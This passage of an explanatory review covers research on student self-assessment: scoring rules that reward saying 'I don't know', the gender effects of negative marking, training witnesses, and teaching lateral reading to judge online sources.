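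It is doubtful that the two-point reward worked, because it seems to have had little effect on what students predicted. The students' predictions averaged about 88% before both exams, while their actual scores rose from 84% to 87%. The predictions of the three groups also differed by only about one point. The promise of points is unlikely to have made these students study harder, since the researchers told everyone right after the prediction, a week before the exam, that there would be no points. The better match between predictions and scores may therefore have been luck.

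### What helped in the more successful courses

Teaching people to judge their own work makes their judgments slightly more accurate on average. Janssen and Lazonder (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Interventions for Monitoring Accuracy in Problem Solving*, combined 35 studies with 3,219 participants. The lessons improved accuracy by 0.25 standard deviations overall, by 0.65 in laboratories and by 0.16 in classrooms. A gain of 0.16 would make the average student who had the lesson more accurate than about 56% of those who did not.

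These studies used tasks such as mathematics and science problems, and Janssen and Lazonder excluded exam-prediction studies such as Osterhage's. Students' exam predictions may be even harder to improve. The average effect was 0.30 when students judged work they had just finished, and 0.15 when they predicted their performance on a future problem. Earlier meta-analyses of other kinds of tasks and lessons found average effects between 0.21 and 0.93, and the largest came from delaying people's judgements in simple recall tasks.

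Specific feedback on students' predictions is the best-supported way to improve them. In their second experiment, Miller and Geraci again offered extra credit but gave more concrete feedback. Low-performing students' predictions improved, although their exam scores did not. The two experiments took place in different semesters, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of feedback, but the result fits other evidence.

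Students don't learn to predict their exam results just by making more predictions. Bol, Hacker and colleagues (2004), in *The Influence of Overt Practice, Achievement Level, and Explanatory Style*, randomly assigned 356 students either to estimate their scores before and after five quizzes or to take the quizzes without estimating. Janssen and Lazonder reviewed this and similar studies and found that the extra estimates helped only when students got feedback on them.

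Explicitly teaching students about overconfidence also seems to help, but researchers have usually combined it with something else. *Opportunities for Self-Evaluation Increase Student Calibration in an Introductory Biology Course* (Osterhage et al., 2019) compared 290 students who learned about overestimation and practised recalling the material with 251 who did not. The first group had better calibration and higher scores on the first exam, but the two groups had different instructors.

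Dewey, Hite and colleagues gave some of their 261 introductory psychology students a lecture warning about overconfidence, detailed exam feedback, and questions to help them reflect on it. These students became better at judging their own performance than a control group, but they did not learn more psychology. The design can't show whether the lecture or the feedback caused the improvement.

The evidence for offering incentives is the least consistent. Gutierrez and Schraw's *Effects of strategy training and incentives on students performance, confidence, and calibration* randomly assigned 107 people to different treatments and found that payment for good performance improved calibration, even though it did not directly reward accurate confidence. Bol and Hacker cite another experiment in which extra credit for accurate judgements worked better than extra credit for higher scores. A reward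 can give students a reason to report their real expectations, but it does not give them feedback on how their last prediction was wrong.

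## What gets students to say "I don't know" instead of guessing?

On most tests a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so a student who doesn't know should guess. Teachers can deduct marks for wrong answers, or leave the scoring alone and teach students that "I don't know" is an acceptable reply. Penalties lead students to leave more blanks, but they also make scores depend partly on students' attitudes to risk. Instruction works less consistently. A warning alone may change nothing, but practice seems to help.

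### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a right answer earns 1 mark and "I don't know" earns 0. The teacher wants students to answer only when their chance of being right is above a threshold *t*, and so deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) marks for a wrong answer. A student whose chance of being right is *p* can then expect this many marks from answering:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering is better than saying "I don't know" if this is more than 0. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

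If a right answer earns 1 mark and "I don't know" earns 0, deducting 0.75/0.25, or 3 marks, for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile only above 75% confidence. A student with an 80% chance of being right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 marks and should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the student should say "I don't know". Researchers have proposed the same rule for scoring language models.

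The rule helps only students who know their own chances of being right. With a threshold of 75%, Cleo from the first section, who was never less than 80% confident, would answer all ten questions, get four wrong and score 6 − 12 = −6. Ben, who was always 60% confident, would decline them all and score 0.

Examiners have traditionally used a much smaller penalty. Formula scoring deducts 1/(*k* − 1) marks for a wrong answer to a question with *k* options. Setting *t*/(1 − *t*) equal to 1/(*k* − 1) gives a threshold of *t* = 1/*k*, the chance of picking the right option at random. With four options, the penalty is a third of a mark and the threshold is 25%. On a true-or-false question, the penalty is a whole mark and the threshold is 50%.

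Blind guessing therefore gains nothing on average, but a student who can rule out even one option should answer. NCME's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (2025), a teaching module from an association of testing specialists, describes a student who doesn't know the answers to 15 four-option questions but can eliminate one wrong option on each. Guessing among the other three should produce 5 right answers and 10 wrong ones, for a score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ marks.

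A student who obeyed an instruction not to guess would have missed out on those marks. With the 3-mark penalty, the same guesses would have led to a net loss of 25 marks. Formula scoring removes the expected gain from blind guessing, but students who are merely unsure still do better by answering.

### Certainty-based marking

University College London (UCL) introduced a different approach in 1994, which the physiologist A. R. Gardner-Medwin describes in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*. Students answer each question and then choose a confidence level of 1, 2 or 3. A right answer earns that number of marks. A wrong answer loses no marks at level 1, 2 marks at level 2 and 6 marks at level 3. The method later became known as certainty-based marking.

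If a student's chance of being right is *p*, the expected mark is *p* at level 1, 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2 at level 2, and 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6 at level 3. Levels 1 and 2 give the same expected mark when *p* = 4*p* − 2, so *p* = 2/3, or about 67%. Levels 2 and 3 give the same expected mark when 4*p* − 2 = 9*p* − 6, so *p* = 80%.

| Chance of being right | Expected mark, level 1 | Expected mark, level 2 | Expected mark, level 3 | Best choice |
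|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 | Level 1 |
| 70% | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | Level 2 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 1.6 | 2.1 | Level 3 |

This is a proper scoring rule with three steps. Students also have no reason to leave a blank, because an answer at level 1 can earn a mark and never loses one. They admit their doubt and still show any partial knowledge.

Small changes to the penalties can ruin the scheme. In a later survey, *Confidence-Based Marking*, Gardner-Medwin discusses a version that deducts 1, 2 and 3 marks for wrong answers at the three confidence levels. The expected mark is then 2*p* − 1 at level 1, twice that at level 2, and three times that at level 3. When *p* is above 50%, level 3 gives the highest expected mark, and when it is below 50%, leaving the answer blank does. Students who followed a teacher's advice to choose level 1 or 2 when unsure would score lower than classmates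 who always chose level 3.

Medical students at UCL seem to have used the original scheme sensibly. In the seven weeks before their exams, they could practise on 376 true-or-false physiology questions. They were right 56% of the time at confidence level 1, 71% at level 2 and 83% at level 3, and each figure falls in the range where that level gives the best expected score. They skipped only 7% of the questions. But in four of the 107 practice sessions, the student was clearly overconfident at level 3.

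These students had volunteered, and the study didn't measure their calibration beforehand, so it can't show whether the marking improved their calibration or they were already as well calibrated when they started. Most of the ranges are also wide. At level 3, a student who is right 81% of the time and one who is always right both count as well calibrated.

Beginners don't seem to adjust to the exact marks at first. For questions with more than two options, UCL tried gentler penalties of 1 mark at level 2 and 4 at level 3, which lower the switching points to 50% and 75%. In more than 10,000 answers, fairly inexperienced users chose levels that fitted the original, stricter penalties better than the gentler ones in force.

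Certainty-based marking made exam results more consistent. Gardner-Medwin compared it with counting right answers on six UCL exams, each with about 350 students and 250 to 300 true-or-false questions. Reliability, here a measure of how consistently the questions rank the same students, was 0.925 out of a possible 1 for the certainty-based marks and 0.873 for the percentage of right answers. By the usual formula relating reliability to test length, an exam scored only on right answers would need about 80% more questions to be as reliable.

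Higher reliability is an improvement only if the extra consistency comes from knowledge. It could also come from boldness, since a student may be about equally bold on every question. The UCL data contain a hint that attitudes matter, because students used level 3 more cautiously in real exams than in practice, although the marking scheme was the same. Students who cared only about their expected score would have been equally cautious in both.

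The method has spread less than its results might suggest. Any teacher on Moodle, a widely used online learning platform, can use the same marking scheme (*Using certainty-based marking*), and Gardner-Medwin is puzzled that so few have taken it up. He describes one obstacle in *Optimisation of certainty-based assessment scores*, which is that the final marks look low. A student who chooses level 3 for every answer and gets 83% right averages about 1.5 marks out of 3, or 49%.

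### "Don't know" in medical progress tests

Medical schools have the longest experience of rewarding "don't know" in regular exams. In a progress test, students from all years of the course answer questions set at the level expected of graduates, often several times a year. First-year students can't answer most of the questions, so many schools add a "don't know" option worth 0 and deduct marks for wrong answers.

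The best experiment on the "don't know" option comes from Dutch radiology training. In *The don't know option in progress testing*, Ravesloot, Van der Schaaf and colleagues (2015) split a true-or-false test into two sets of 100 questions and randomly divided 337 trainee radiologists into two groups. Each group took one set with a "don't know" option and a 1-mark penalty for wrong answers, and then the other set with neither. The groups took the sets in opposite order, so the researchers could compare results on the same questions under both formats.

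On the first set, trainees with a "don't know" option got about 53% of questions right and 21% wrong, and chose "don't know" for 26%. Those without the option got 65% right and 35% wrong. The option therefore removed about 14 wrong answers and 13 right ones per 100 questions. On the second set, it removed about 15 of each.

These figures, calculated from the group averages, suggest that trainees used the option well. If they had answered the questions they declined, they would have been right about half the time, no better than chance, so on average the only correct answers they gave up were lucky guesses.

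The "I don't know" option also raised average reliability from 0.62 to 0.74, as one would expect if students chose it instead of guessing. In nine of the ten comparisons, a test without the option would have needed 33 to 230 more questions to be equally reliable.

By contrast, Cecilio-Fernandes, Medema and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of formula and number-right scoring in undergraduate medical training*, found that penalties lowered reliability in a similar experiment with 298 Dutch medical students in their second to fourth years. Reliability was 0.80 and 0.82 on the two tests without penalties, and 0.73 and 0.77 with them. They used a different statistical model and left out first-year students, who would have had to guess most often. Whether penalties improve reliability probably depends on how much blind guessing there is to remove.

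### Do penalties measure willingness to take risks?

The main objection to penalties for wrong answers is that two students who know the same amount can get different scores because one is more willing to guess. Ravesloot and colleagues tested this by comparing trainees who had the same length of training and the same score on the questions without penalties. Those who chose "don't know" more often scored lower on the questions with penalties. How often trainees chose "don't know" explained 8% of the variation in scores, while knowledge explained 27%. More knowledgeable trainees lost more by choosing "don't know", perhaps because their guesses would have been better.

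The 8% is probably an overestimate of the effect of caution. The set without penalties was not very reliable, so two trainees with equal scores on it could still differ in what they knew. The one who knew less would choose "don't know" more often and score lower on the set with penalties, even if both were equally cautious.

A change in the Dutch national progress test for medical students gives stronger evidence for the objection. In 2022 the schools replaced their test, which had a "don't know" option, with one that adapts its difficulty to the student and requires an answer to every question. *The Effect of the Question Mark Option in Progress Testing* (Van Wijk, Donkers and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of 5,914 students on both tests. Among students with the same score on the old test, those who had left more questions unanswered generally did better on the new one.

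Suppose a true-or-false test of 100 questions gives 1 mark for each right answer and takes off 1 mark for each wrong one. One student gets 60 right and 20 wrong and skips 20, and another gets 50 right and 10 wrong and skips 40. Both score 40. If they had no idea about the questions they skipped and then guessed at them, both could expect 70 right answers in total. The second student could expect to do better than the first only if that student had partly known some of the answers.

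The effect was largest among first-year students. Those who had skipped one standard deviation more questions than others with the same score on the old test did about 0.47 standard deviations better on the new one. Among fifth-year students, the difference was 0.22. In some fifth-year groups, frequent skippers did worse on the new test, and van Wijk and colleagues suggest that these students had learned to skip questions strategically. However, the tests also differed in other ways, and the study did not directly measure students' attitudes to risk.

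Much of the debate is about whether penalties for wrong answers disadvantage women. *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess* reports a laboratory experiment in which everyone answered every history question when there was no penalty. With a penalty, women answered significantly fewer questions than men, although both groups knew the subject equally well and were equally confident. Differences in willingness to take risks explained less than half of the gap.

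Kelly and Dennick (2009), in *Evidence of gender bias in True-False-Abstain medical examinations*, analysed 359 course results from eight years at a British medical school. They found that the odds of men significantly outscoring women on a course were 16.7 times as high if the exam included true-or-false questions with negative marking.

The 16.7 figure compares courses, so it does not mean that a male student was 16.7 times as likely to beat a female one. Women did better in 85 of the 111 courses where the sexes differed at all. In 15 exams with a large male advantage, women left 3% more questions unanswered than men and got 3% fewer right, with no difference in wrong answers. That gap is small, and it comes from exams that Kelly and Dennick chose because men had done much better in them.

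Studies disagree about how penalties for wrong answers affect the gender gap in scores. Coffman and Klinowski (2020), in *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, found that removing penalties narrowed the gender gaps in both skipped questions and scores. But *Gender Differences in Academic Performance* describes a field experiment in which more than 500 Spanish economics students sat an exam with penalties on a randomly chosen part of the questions. Women did better than men on both parts, and by more on the part with penalties.

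In the Dutch radiology experiment, women chose "don't know" about 3 percentage points more often than men with similar knowledge. They were also better at choosing which questions to decline, and the two effects cancelled out. In *Hit or Miss*, Akyol, Key and Krishna (2016) estimated that women were significantly more risk-averse than men in the Turkish university entrance exam, but that this had little effect on their scores. They concluded that the gain in accuracy justifies negative marking.

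A general dislike of risk also can't explain why women skip more questions than men in some subjects but not others. *Gender differences in leaving questions blank on high-stakes standardized tests*, another analysis of Turkish admissions tests, found a significant gender gap only among students in the quantitative track. Among those students, the gap was larger in mathematics, while in literature men skipped more. Something specific to the subject, such as how good students think they are at it, seems to matter as well.

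### Replies to the objection

Some defenders of penalties reply that the test should also measure whether students know when not to answer. A doctor who guesses confidently is more dangerous than one who looks something up. *The progress test of medicine*, an account of the Dutch experience, concedes that forcing students to answer makes better use of their partial knowledge, but defends the "don't know" option because students should learn that they can't know everything.

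This is a defence of rewarding students for judging their own knowledge well, but not for being bold. A total score can't separate the two. A cautious student who is 60% sure of an answer but declines to give it may have judged the odds well and just dislike losing marks. Under the true-or-false penalty, that student loses 0.2 marks on average by declining, and a teacher who sees only the total will mistake the caution for ignorance.

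Letting students express degrees of confidence deals with more of the problem. At UCL, Gardner-Medwin compared 190 women with 141 men and found no significant gender difference in the percentage of right answers at any confidence level, in exams or in practice. Most had already used the system a good deal, so he accepts that beginners might differ. Attitudes to risk still affect marks under certainty-based marking, since a cautious student can choose level 2 when level 3 would give a higher expected mark. But this usually loses fewer marks than leaving a blank, and feedback on the percentage right at each level shows students when they are too cautious.

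A recent experiment on an intelligence test supports this reply. In *Gender, confidence, and the mismeasure of intelligence, competitiveness, and literacy*, Harrison, Ross and Swarthout (2026) let people report their confidence and paid them for doing so truthfully. According to a news report (Petrova, 2026), participants spread 80 tokens over eight possible answers to each puzzle and earned up to $2 for putting them all on the right one. Women scored lower than men in the traditional format and higher with the tokens.

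Harrison and colleagues also used tokens for a question about interest and inflation. Women often answer "do not know" to this kind of question in surveys. The gender difference in knowledge was tiny and not statistically significant. The women had been more open than the men about being unsure, and counting "do not know" as ignorance would have missed what they did know.

### Teaching witnesses to say "I don't know"

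Children often feel that they ought to give an adult an answer, even when they aren't being graded, as in a police interview. Many try to answer even nonsense questions or questions about things they never saw. Interviewers therefore often begin with a few ground rules, including that the child may say "I don't know".

To test whether this works, researchers show children an event and later ask some questions they can answer and some they cannot. Without the answerable ones, a child could get full marks by replying "I don't know" to everything.

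A warning may have no effect. In one experiment, 84 children aged six, eight and ten watched a short film about making sugar and answered questions about it a week later. Half of them first heard a warning about the questions to come. The warning neither increased appropriate "don't know" replies nor changed the number of right answers. Older children did better whether or not they were warned.

Practising the reply seems to help more than instructions alone. A Japanese project in KAKEN, a database of publicly funded research, divided children aged five to eight into three groups. One practised saying "don't know" and "don't understand", another practised with cards for the two replies, and the third only heard the instructions. The cards worked best for teaching children to distinguish the two replies. Children who had only heard the instructions were the most likely to agree with misleading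 questions.

The cards may have helped because children could choose a reply instead of having to think of one while an adult waited. The social situation affects how children respond. When 149 children aged five to nine were asked about a staged event, they did consistently well on answerable questions, but their replies to unanswerable ones depended on how the interviewer worded the question and whether the interviewer had seen the event.

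Training can also reduce adults' mistakes. In *Improving Responding to Questions*, Scoboria, Memon and colleagues (2013) showed adults a video of a burglary. Twenty-five minutes later, they trained half of them to consider how confident they were in each answer and where it came from. The trained group made fewer errors and more often rejected unanswerable questions. A second study ruled out the possibility that training had only alerted people that some questions were unanswerable.

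When trained adults gave an answer, it was also more likely to be a correct answer to an answerable question. They may still have held back some right answers, because the share of right answers can rise while their number falls. If a witness gives 30 right answers and 10 wrong ones before training, and 24 right and 3 wrong afterwards, accuracy rises from 75% to 89%, but the police get six fewer true details. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the case, just as a teacher's choice of penalty depends on how serious a mistake is.

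### Humble attitudes and humble answers

Schools can also try to teach intellectual humility, the attitude behind "I don't know". It is the readiness to recognise that one's knowledge has limits and that one's beliefs may be wrong. Researchers often measure it by asking students how far they agree with statements about themselves, such as that they are willing to admit a mistake.

A questionnaire like this is a weak test of a lesson on humility, because students learn from the lesson which answers sound humble. Higher scores may reflect only a change in how they describe themselves. A behavioural test would mix answerable and unanswerable questions, as the studies of child witnesses do.

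Students can like certainty-based marking, which asks them to say how sure they are of each answer, without scoring higher because of it. Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), in *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, found that 94% of the medical students they surveyed considered it useful and 78% considered it fair. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, used it in practice tests and found that students thought better of the course but did not score higher in the final exam.

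An exam score measures knowledge, so students could have become better at recognising what they didn't know without scoring higher. But long practice at declining questions doesn't guarantee that students will get better at this. Dutch medical students used to have a "don't know" option in up to 24 progress tests over six years. Van Wijk and colleagues cite an earlier study in which students' judgements of their own knowledge became less accurate over time. They think it more likely that senior students had become better at taking the test than at judging what they knew.

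## Can students be taught to check who is behind a source?

Students who recognise that they don't know something still have to decide which sources to believe. Professional fact-checkers leave an unfamiliar web page almost at once and use other sites to find out who is behind it, which is called lateral reading. A few hours of lessons can get many students to do the same, but a large minority don't adopt the practice. The lessons also improve how students search more than how well they judge what they find.

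### How fact-checkers judge a website

For *Lateral Reading* (2017), Wineburg and McGrew studied how skilled people evaluate websites. They watched 10 professional fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 first-year Stanford students assess live sites while thinking aloud. Everyone could search the internet freely. The historians seemed likely to do well because they judge documents for a living.

In one task, participants had up to ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics, with 64,000 members, is the world's largest professional organisation of pediatricians. The American College of Pediatricians has perhaps 200 to 500 members and broke away in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Its article advised schools not to treat any group of students as particularly at risk, although gay students are bullied more than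 their classmates.

Another task used an article on minimumwage.com that argued higher wages in the United States would raise food prices and eliminate jobs. A public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels had created the site. After five minutes, the researchers told anyone still stuck that another person or organisation was paying for the site, and gave them three more minutes.

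| | Fact-checkers | Historians | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged the Academy more reliable | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Found the firm behind minimumwage.com | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Average time to find it, among those who did | 3 min 25 s | 6 min | 6 min 59 s |

Sixty percent of the students thought the College was more reliable than the Academy. Eight of the ten historians and 16 of the 25 students left the College's page at some point, but few tried to find out about the organisation behind it. Most relied on surface features such as its name, logo, layout and references. Seven of the ten historians mentioned the College's reference list, which cited journals such as *Pediatrics*, and several said it made them trust the article more. The list also included two Yahoo News blog posts and an online dictionary. One student preferred the College largely because its article had bullet points,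 clear headings and no advertisements.

### One website, step by step

A careful reader of minimumwage.com would have found little wrong with it. The article linked to the *New York Times*, and the site had a section for research reports. Its "About" page described it as a project of the Employment Policies Institute, a non-profit that sponsored "nonpartisan research" by university economists.

One fact-checker worked out what was going on in a little over two minutes:

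1. She glanced at the article for six seconds, then opened the "About" page and found the institute's name.
2. She opened the institute's own website in a new tab, read its description of itself and dismissed it as "profoundly not helpful".
3. After just over half a minute, she searched for the institute's name. She read the short extracts under the search results, skipped the first four and chose an entry on SourceWatch, which described the institute as one of several front groups created by a public relations firm.
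4. The entry quoted a *New York Times* reporter who had visited the institute and seen no evidence that it had an office there. She followed the citation to a National Public Radio story and searched the text for the institute's name to confirm this.
5. Only then did she return to the original article, which she now saw as promoting an agenda.

She used the "About" page only to get a name to search for, then checked the first outside source against a second. The fact-checkers visited six sites on average before reaching a conclusion about minimumwage.com.

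Leaving the page isn't enough if the search goes badly. One historian opened a new tab too, but she typed "minimum wage.com" with a space and got a full page of results from the organisation she was investigating. Adding "conservative?" produced more results from the organisation, so she went back to the site and tried to judge its research herself.

In a third task, the fact-checkers were slower than the Stanford students but used better sources. Participants had to find out who had paid the legal costs of nine students who sued California over job protections for teachers. The Stanford students named the donor in 1 minute 42 seconds on average, while the fact-checkers took 2 minutes 8 seconds. But the fact-checkers scored 3.6 out of 4 for the quality of their sources, and the Stanford students scored 2.3. The fact-checkers read through the search results before clicking on anything, which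 Wineburg and McGrew call "click restraint", and they confirmed the name on reliable sites.

The study was small, and it compared people who differed in much more than their method. The fact-checkers already knew which news sites lean left or right and how companies push their pages up the search results. Someone who copied their steps without that knowledge might do worse, so the study can't show whether lateral reading can be taught.

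### Why checklists fail

Schools and libraries have often taught students to evaluate a website with a checklist. A popular one, the CRAAP test, covers currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose. With others, students check whether the page names an author, looks professional, gives contact details or has an address ending in .org. Wineburg and McGrew found lists with as many as 30 questions.

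Checklists can mislead students because a website's owner controls most of the answers. Anyone can add references, hire a designer and correct the spelling. The Employment Policies Institute had a .org address and was legally a charity, so a checklist would have made it look more trustworthy.

Students can find it hard to judge a source's claims directly. *What kind of digital media literacy*, an article for the British security research centre CREST, describes Canadian students who tried to think critically about a website's claims but didn't know enough about the subject. Lateral reading is easier because students check who is behind the source instead. A student who can't evaluate research on the minimum wage can still find out that a lobbying firm is behind the research.

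Checklists can also lead students to reject good sources. Wineburg and his colleagues later built a lesson around the website of the Against Malaria Foundation, which has a .com address, a plain design and prominent requests for donations. Students who search elsewhere learn that GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, rates the charity as highly cost-effective.

An online experiment with 1,336 people supports the case against judging by surface features. Participants who learned to look for cues in the content, such as unusual formatting, became more sceptical of both true and false news, while those who learned to consult outside sources got better at telling the two apart.

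The digital literacy specialist Mike Caulfield developed SIFT, which replaces the checklist with four actions. The reader stops before reading further or sharing, investigates the source, finds better coverage, and traces claims, quotes and images back to their original context. The last three involve leaving the page.

The third step is useful when the source is obscure or doesn't matter much. Educators Technology's *What Is Lateral Reading* (2023) gives the example of an article that calls a teaching method revolutionary. The reader can look up what reputable education journals have written about the method, regardless of who wrote the article.

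### Six lessons in a US school district

Most students don't discover lateral reading on their own, so researchers have tried teaching it. In Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues' *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), high-school teachers in one urban district gave six lessons of about an hour each over three months. The 271 students who took them improved significantly more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary government classes. The researchers randomised groups rather than individual students, and Stanford Graduate School of Education called the study the first randomised experiment on this curriculum in an urban school district.

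Scores had also risen in an earlier trial of the lessons with 441 students, but that trial had no control group. After reviewing students' answers and talking with their teachers, the researchers concluded that the lessons covered too many strategies, so they rewrote them to spend more time on lateral reading.

In the sample lesson that Wineburg and colleagues published, the teacher first demonstrates the wrong method by examining the malaria charity's address, design and wording. The class agrees that this has revealed nothing about who runs the charity. Students then look the charity up in groups. They do the same with a post by a doctor with more than 280,000 followers, and find that US regulators have repeatedly warned him about illegal health claims for his products.

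According to Edutopia's *What Fact-Checkers Know About Media Literacy*, the researchers gave full credit on an exercise about minimumwage.com only to students who looked past the site's professional appearance and found the organisation behind it, any hidden motives and other sources that might challenge its claims. One task in the final test used a climate change website sponsored by fossil fuel companies. Success on that task would be near transfer, because the subject was new but the kind of trick was the same.

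Other tasks went a little further. One asked students to choose between a well-sourced Wikipedia article on gun control and a page that had a Duke University address but carried material from the National Rifle Association, a gun lobby. But the researchers who designed the lessons also wrote the test, and lessons tend to look more effective on such tests than on independent ones.

### A college civics course

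In *Improving college students' fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction*, Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues (2021) compared two groups of civics students at a large public university in the United States. One group of 136 had six classes and three homework assignments on an earlier version of Caulfield's method. The other 94 had the usual civics lessons from the same four instructors.

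Students evaluated four pieces of online content before the lessons and four different ones about two weeks after the last lesson. They rated how much they trusted each one and explained why. Some of the content was accurate, including a strange report that a school district had armed its students with rocks, so students couldn't do well by rejecting everything. To get full marks, they had to search beyond the original page and give an acceptable trust rating.

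| Type of content | Taught students with full marks, before → after | Control students with full marks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 1.5% → 28.7% | 3.2% → 1.1% |
| Post or video from an interested group | 1.5% → 14.2% | 1.1% → 1.2% |
| Science or medical article | 2.2% → 24.3% | 2.2% → 0.0% |
| News story | 2.2% → 43.7% | 2.2% → 1.1% |

The lessons clearly changed what students did, but the taught students still got full marks on only about one of the four problems on average. They did worst on the posts and videos from interested groups, such as a mining association's video about coal, where it matters most to ask who is behind the message. Any trust rating except the two extremes was acceptable for these, so most students who missed full marks had probably not searched for the source at all.

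The table also exaggerates the difference in judgement between the two groups. A student who reached the right conclusion without searching could score no more than 2 out of 4, so the control students were unlikely to score well. The researchers relied on students' written explanations, and the taught students had more reason to mention a search. The test was also aligned with the teaching, and Caulfield co-wrote the study. The results are good evidence that students learned the procedure, but weaker evidence that they became better judges of sources.

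### The Canadian programme

CTRL-F, a programme run by the Canadian civic education charity CIVIX, teaches students to investigate sources, check claims and trace information to its original context. According to Canadian Teacher Magazine's *The Case for a Lateral Reading Approach to Online Source Evaluation*, 80 teachers each spent about seven hours teaching it to students in grades 7 to 12 in the 2020/21 school year.

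Brodsky, Brooks and colleagues studied 2,278 Canadian students in *Instruction Increases Canadian Students’ Preference for and Use of Lateral Reading Strategies*. Their controlled comparison included only 316 students who took the programme and 287 who did not but were in other classes with the same teachers. After the lessons, the students who took the programme had a stronger preference for lateral reading and used it more.

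The results did not vary with how teachers delivered the programme, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to use it widely, but they did vary with students' demographic background. A later test of 994 students who had taken the programme found that they had kept their gains.

### Better searching, slightly better judgement

*Judging a text by its author* (Fendt, Muth and Edelsbrunner, 2025), the largest review of lessons in judging sources, combined 64 controlled studies, 14 of them on lateral reading. The lateral reading lessons had an average effect of 0.55 standard deviations, enough to put the average taught student above about 71% of untaught students. Three older approaches, including teaching students to analyse documents as historians do, had effects between 0.35 and 0.42.

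The advantage of lateral reading is uncertain because the plausible ranges for the four averages overlap. Results also varied so much between studies that a new trial of lateral reading could plausibly find anything from moderate harm (−0.34) to a very large benefit (1.44).

The averages may also be too high. Fendt and colleagues thought it unlikely that unpublished failures had distorted the results, but one of their checks suggested that only about 16% of results would be statistically significant if researchers had reported everything they found. About half were. Another check lowered the estimate of the overall effect of all four approaches from 0.42 to 0.36.

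Across all four approaches, the lessons improved people's search behaviour by 0.51 standard deviations but their judgements of credibility by only 0.29. The smaller gain in judgement fits the results of the civics course, where students learned the procedure but often didn't get full marks, and of the largest recent trial, which measured judgement directly.

*Boosting Media Literacy Using Lateral Reading and Online Search Interventions* (2026) reports a randomised study of 2,666 adults, representative of the German population. One group learned lateral reading to tell trustworthy news outlets from untrustworthy ones. Another learned to search for evidence about specific claims, and a control group learned neither.

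Both kinds of training seem to have made people search more, but they improved discernment only slightly, and some of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. On average, lateral reading reduced trust in bad sources, while searching for evidence about claims increased trust in good ones. A programme like SIFT that teaches both methods might therefore do better than either alone, although the trial did not test the combination.

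Two weeks later, discernment had improved in all three groups, and the trained groups were no longer distinguishably better than the control group. Everyone may have learned something from taking the first test. The result is still sobering, because the participants were ordinary adults who had not had hours of practice in a course.

### Who did not learn it, and why

In the civics course, 39% of the taught students did not get full marks on any of the four final problems. Before the lessons, these students knew as much about the media as their classmates and were no less likely to use lateral reading, though hardly anyone did. General knowledge about bias and persuasion in the media was not enough to make students check a source.

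The students who never got full marks had attempted an average of 1.8 of the 3 homework assignments, compared with 2.2 among the others. Practice may have helped, but hard-working students may also have paid more attention in class or written fuller explanations on the test. The odds of full marks also varied by instructor, and were about four times as high with the most successful instructor as with the least successful.

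The unsuccessful students had also trusted Wikipedia more before the course, which is odd, because the lessons recommended Wikipedia for looking up sources. Brodsky and colleagues suggest that students who had learned to distrust the site found this advice more memorable. They compared the two groups on several characteristics without a firm prediction, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

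Reading comprehension probably also matters. Lateral reading involves less reading of the original page, but students have to make sense of search results and quickly find the relevant sentence in an unfamiliar article. *Fact-checking Instruction Strengthens the Association between Attitudes and Use of Lateral Reading* followed 157 college students through a semester-long online course. Their reading comprehension affected how much they used lateral reading afterwards, partly by affecting how much they preferred it. Weaker readers may avoid the strategy because they find it laborious. If so, easier texts or more practice with search results would help them more than being told again to leave the page.

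Students also need to know what to look for when they leave a page to check its source. *Discussing Credibility and Corroboration*, a 2026 study in the *American Educational Research Journal*, analysed how students in two high-school government classes talked about sources and claims during lateral reading lessons. The lessons taught students to look up a source but did not directly explain what makes one credible, and students often judged a source only by its perspective. A student who does this would miss the difference in expertise between a medical association and a patients' campaign group that both favour the same treatment.

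## Do these lessons teach judgement or only suspicion?

Lessons about misinformation can reduce belief in false claims without making students any better at telling them from true ones. Some students become more suspicious and reject true claims as well. Researchers have often missed this because they tested people mainly on false claims. The risk seems greatest with lessons about manipulation tactics, although researchers disagree about how serious it is.

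### Fewer false beliefs, same judgement

Suppose a teacher shows a student 50 true posts and 50 false ones, before and after a lesson, and asks which ones the student believes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True posts accepted | 40 of 50 (80%) | 28 of 50 (56%) |
| False posts accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| Discernment | 40 points | 40 points |
| Posts judged correctly | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |

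The student now believes 60% fewer false posts, so a teacher who tested only false posts would call the lesson a success. But the student also rejects 12 more true posts. The student has learned general scepticism, with no change in total accuracy or in discernment, which is the share of true claims someone accepts minus the share of false claims they accept.

This student would probably do worse outside the test, because most news people see online is true. If 90 of every 100 posts were true, the student would have judged 78 correctly before the lesson and about 59 after it.

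Psychologists separate the two kinds of change with signal detection analysis, which assumes that people accept a claim when it seems true enough to pass some cut-off. One measure is how well they tell true claims from false ones, wherever the cut-off is. Another, called response bias, is how strict the cut-off is.

### Three video lessons in Italian classrooms

Martini, Floris and colleagues, in *The impact of interventions against science disinformation in high school students*, randomly assigned 100 classes in northern Italy to one of three video lessons or a control group. They analysed answers from 2,288 students. The videos lasted about 19 minutes on average:

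- One taught lateral reading and click restraint. The presenter demonstrated both by checking a real report about polar bears.
- Another explained cognitive biases, such as the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.
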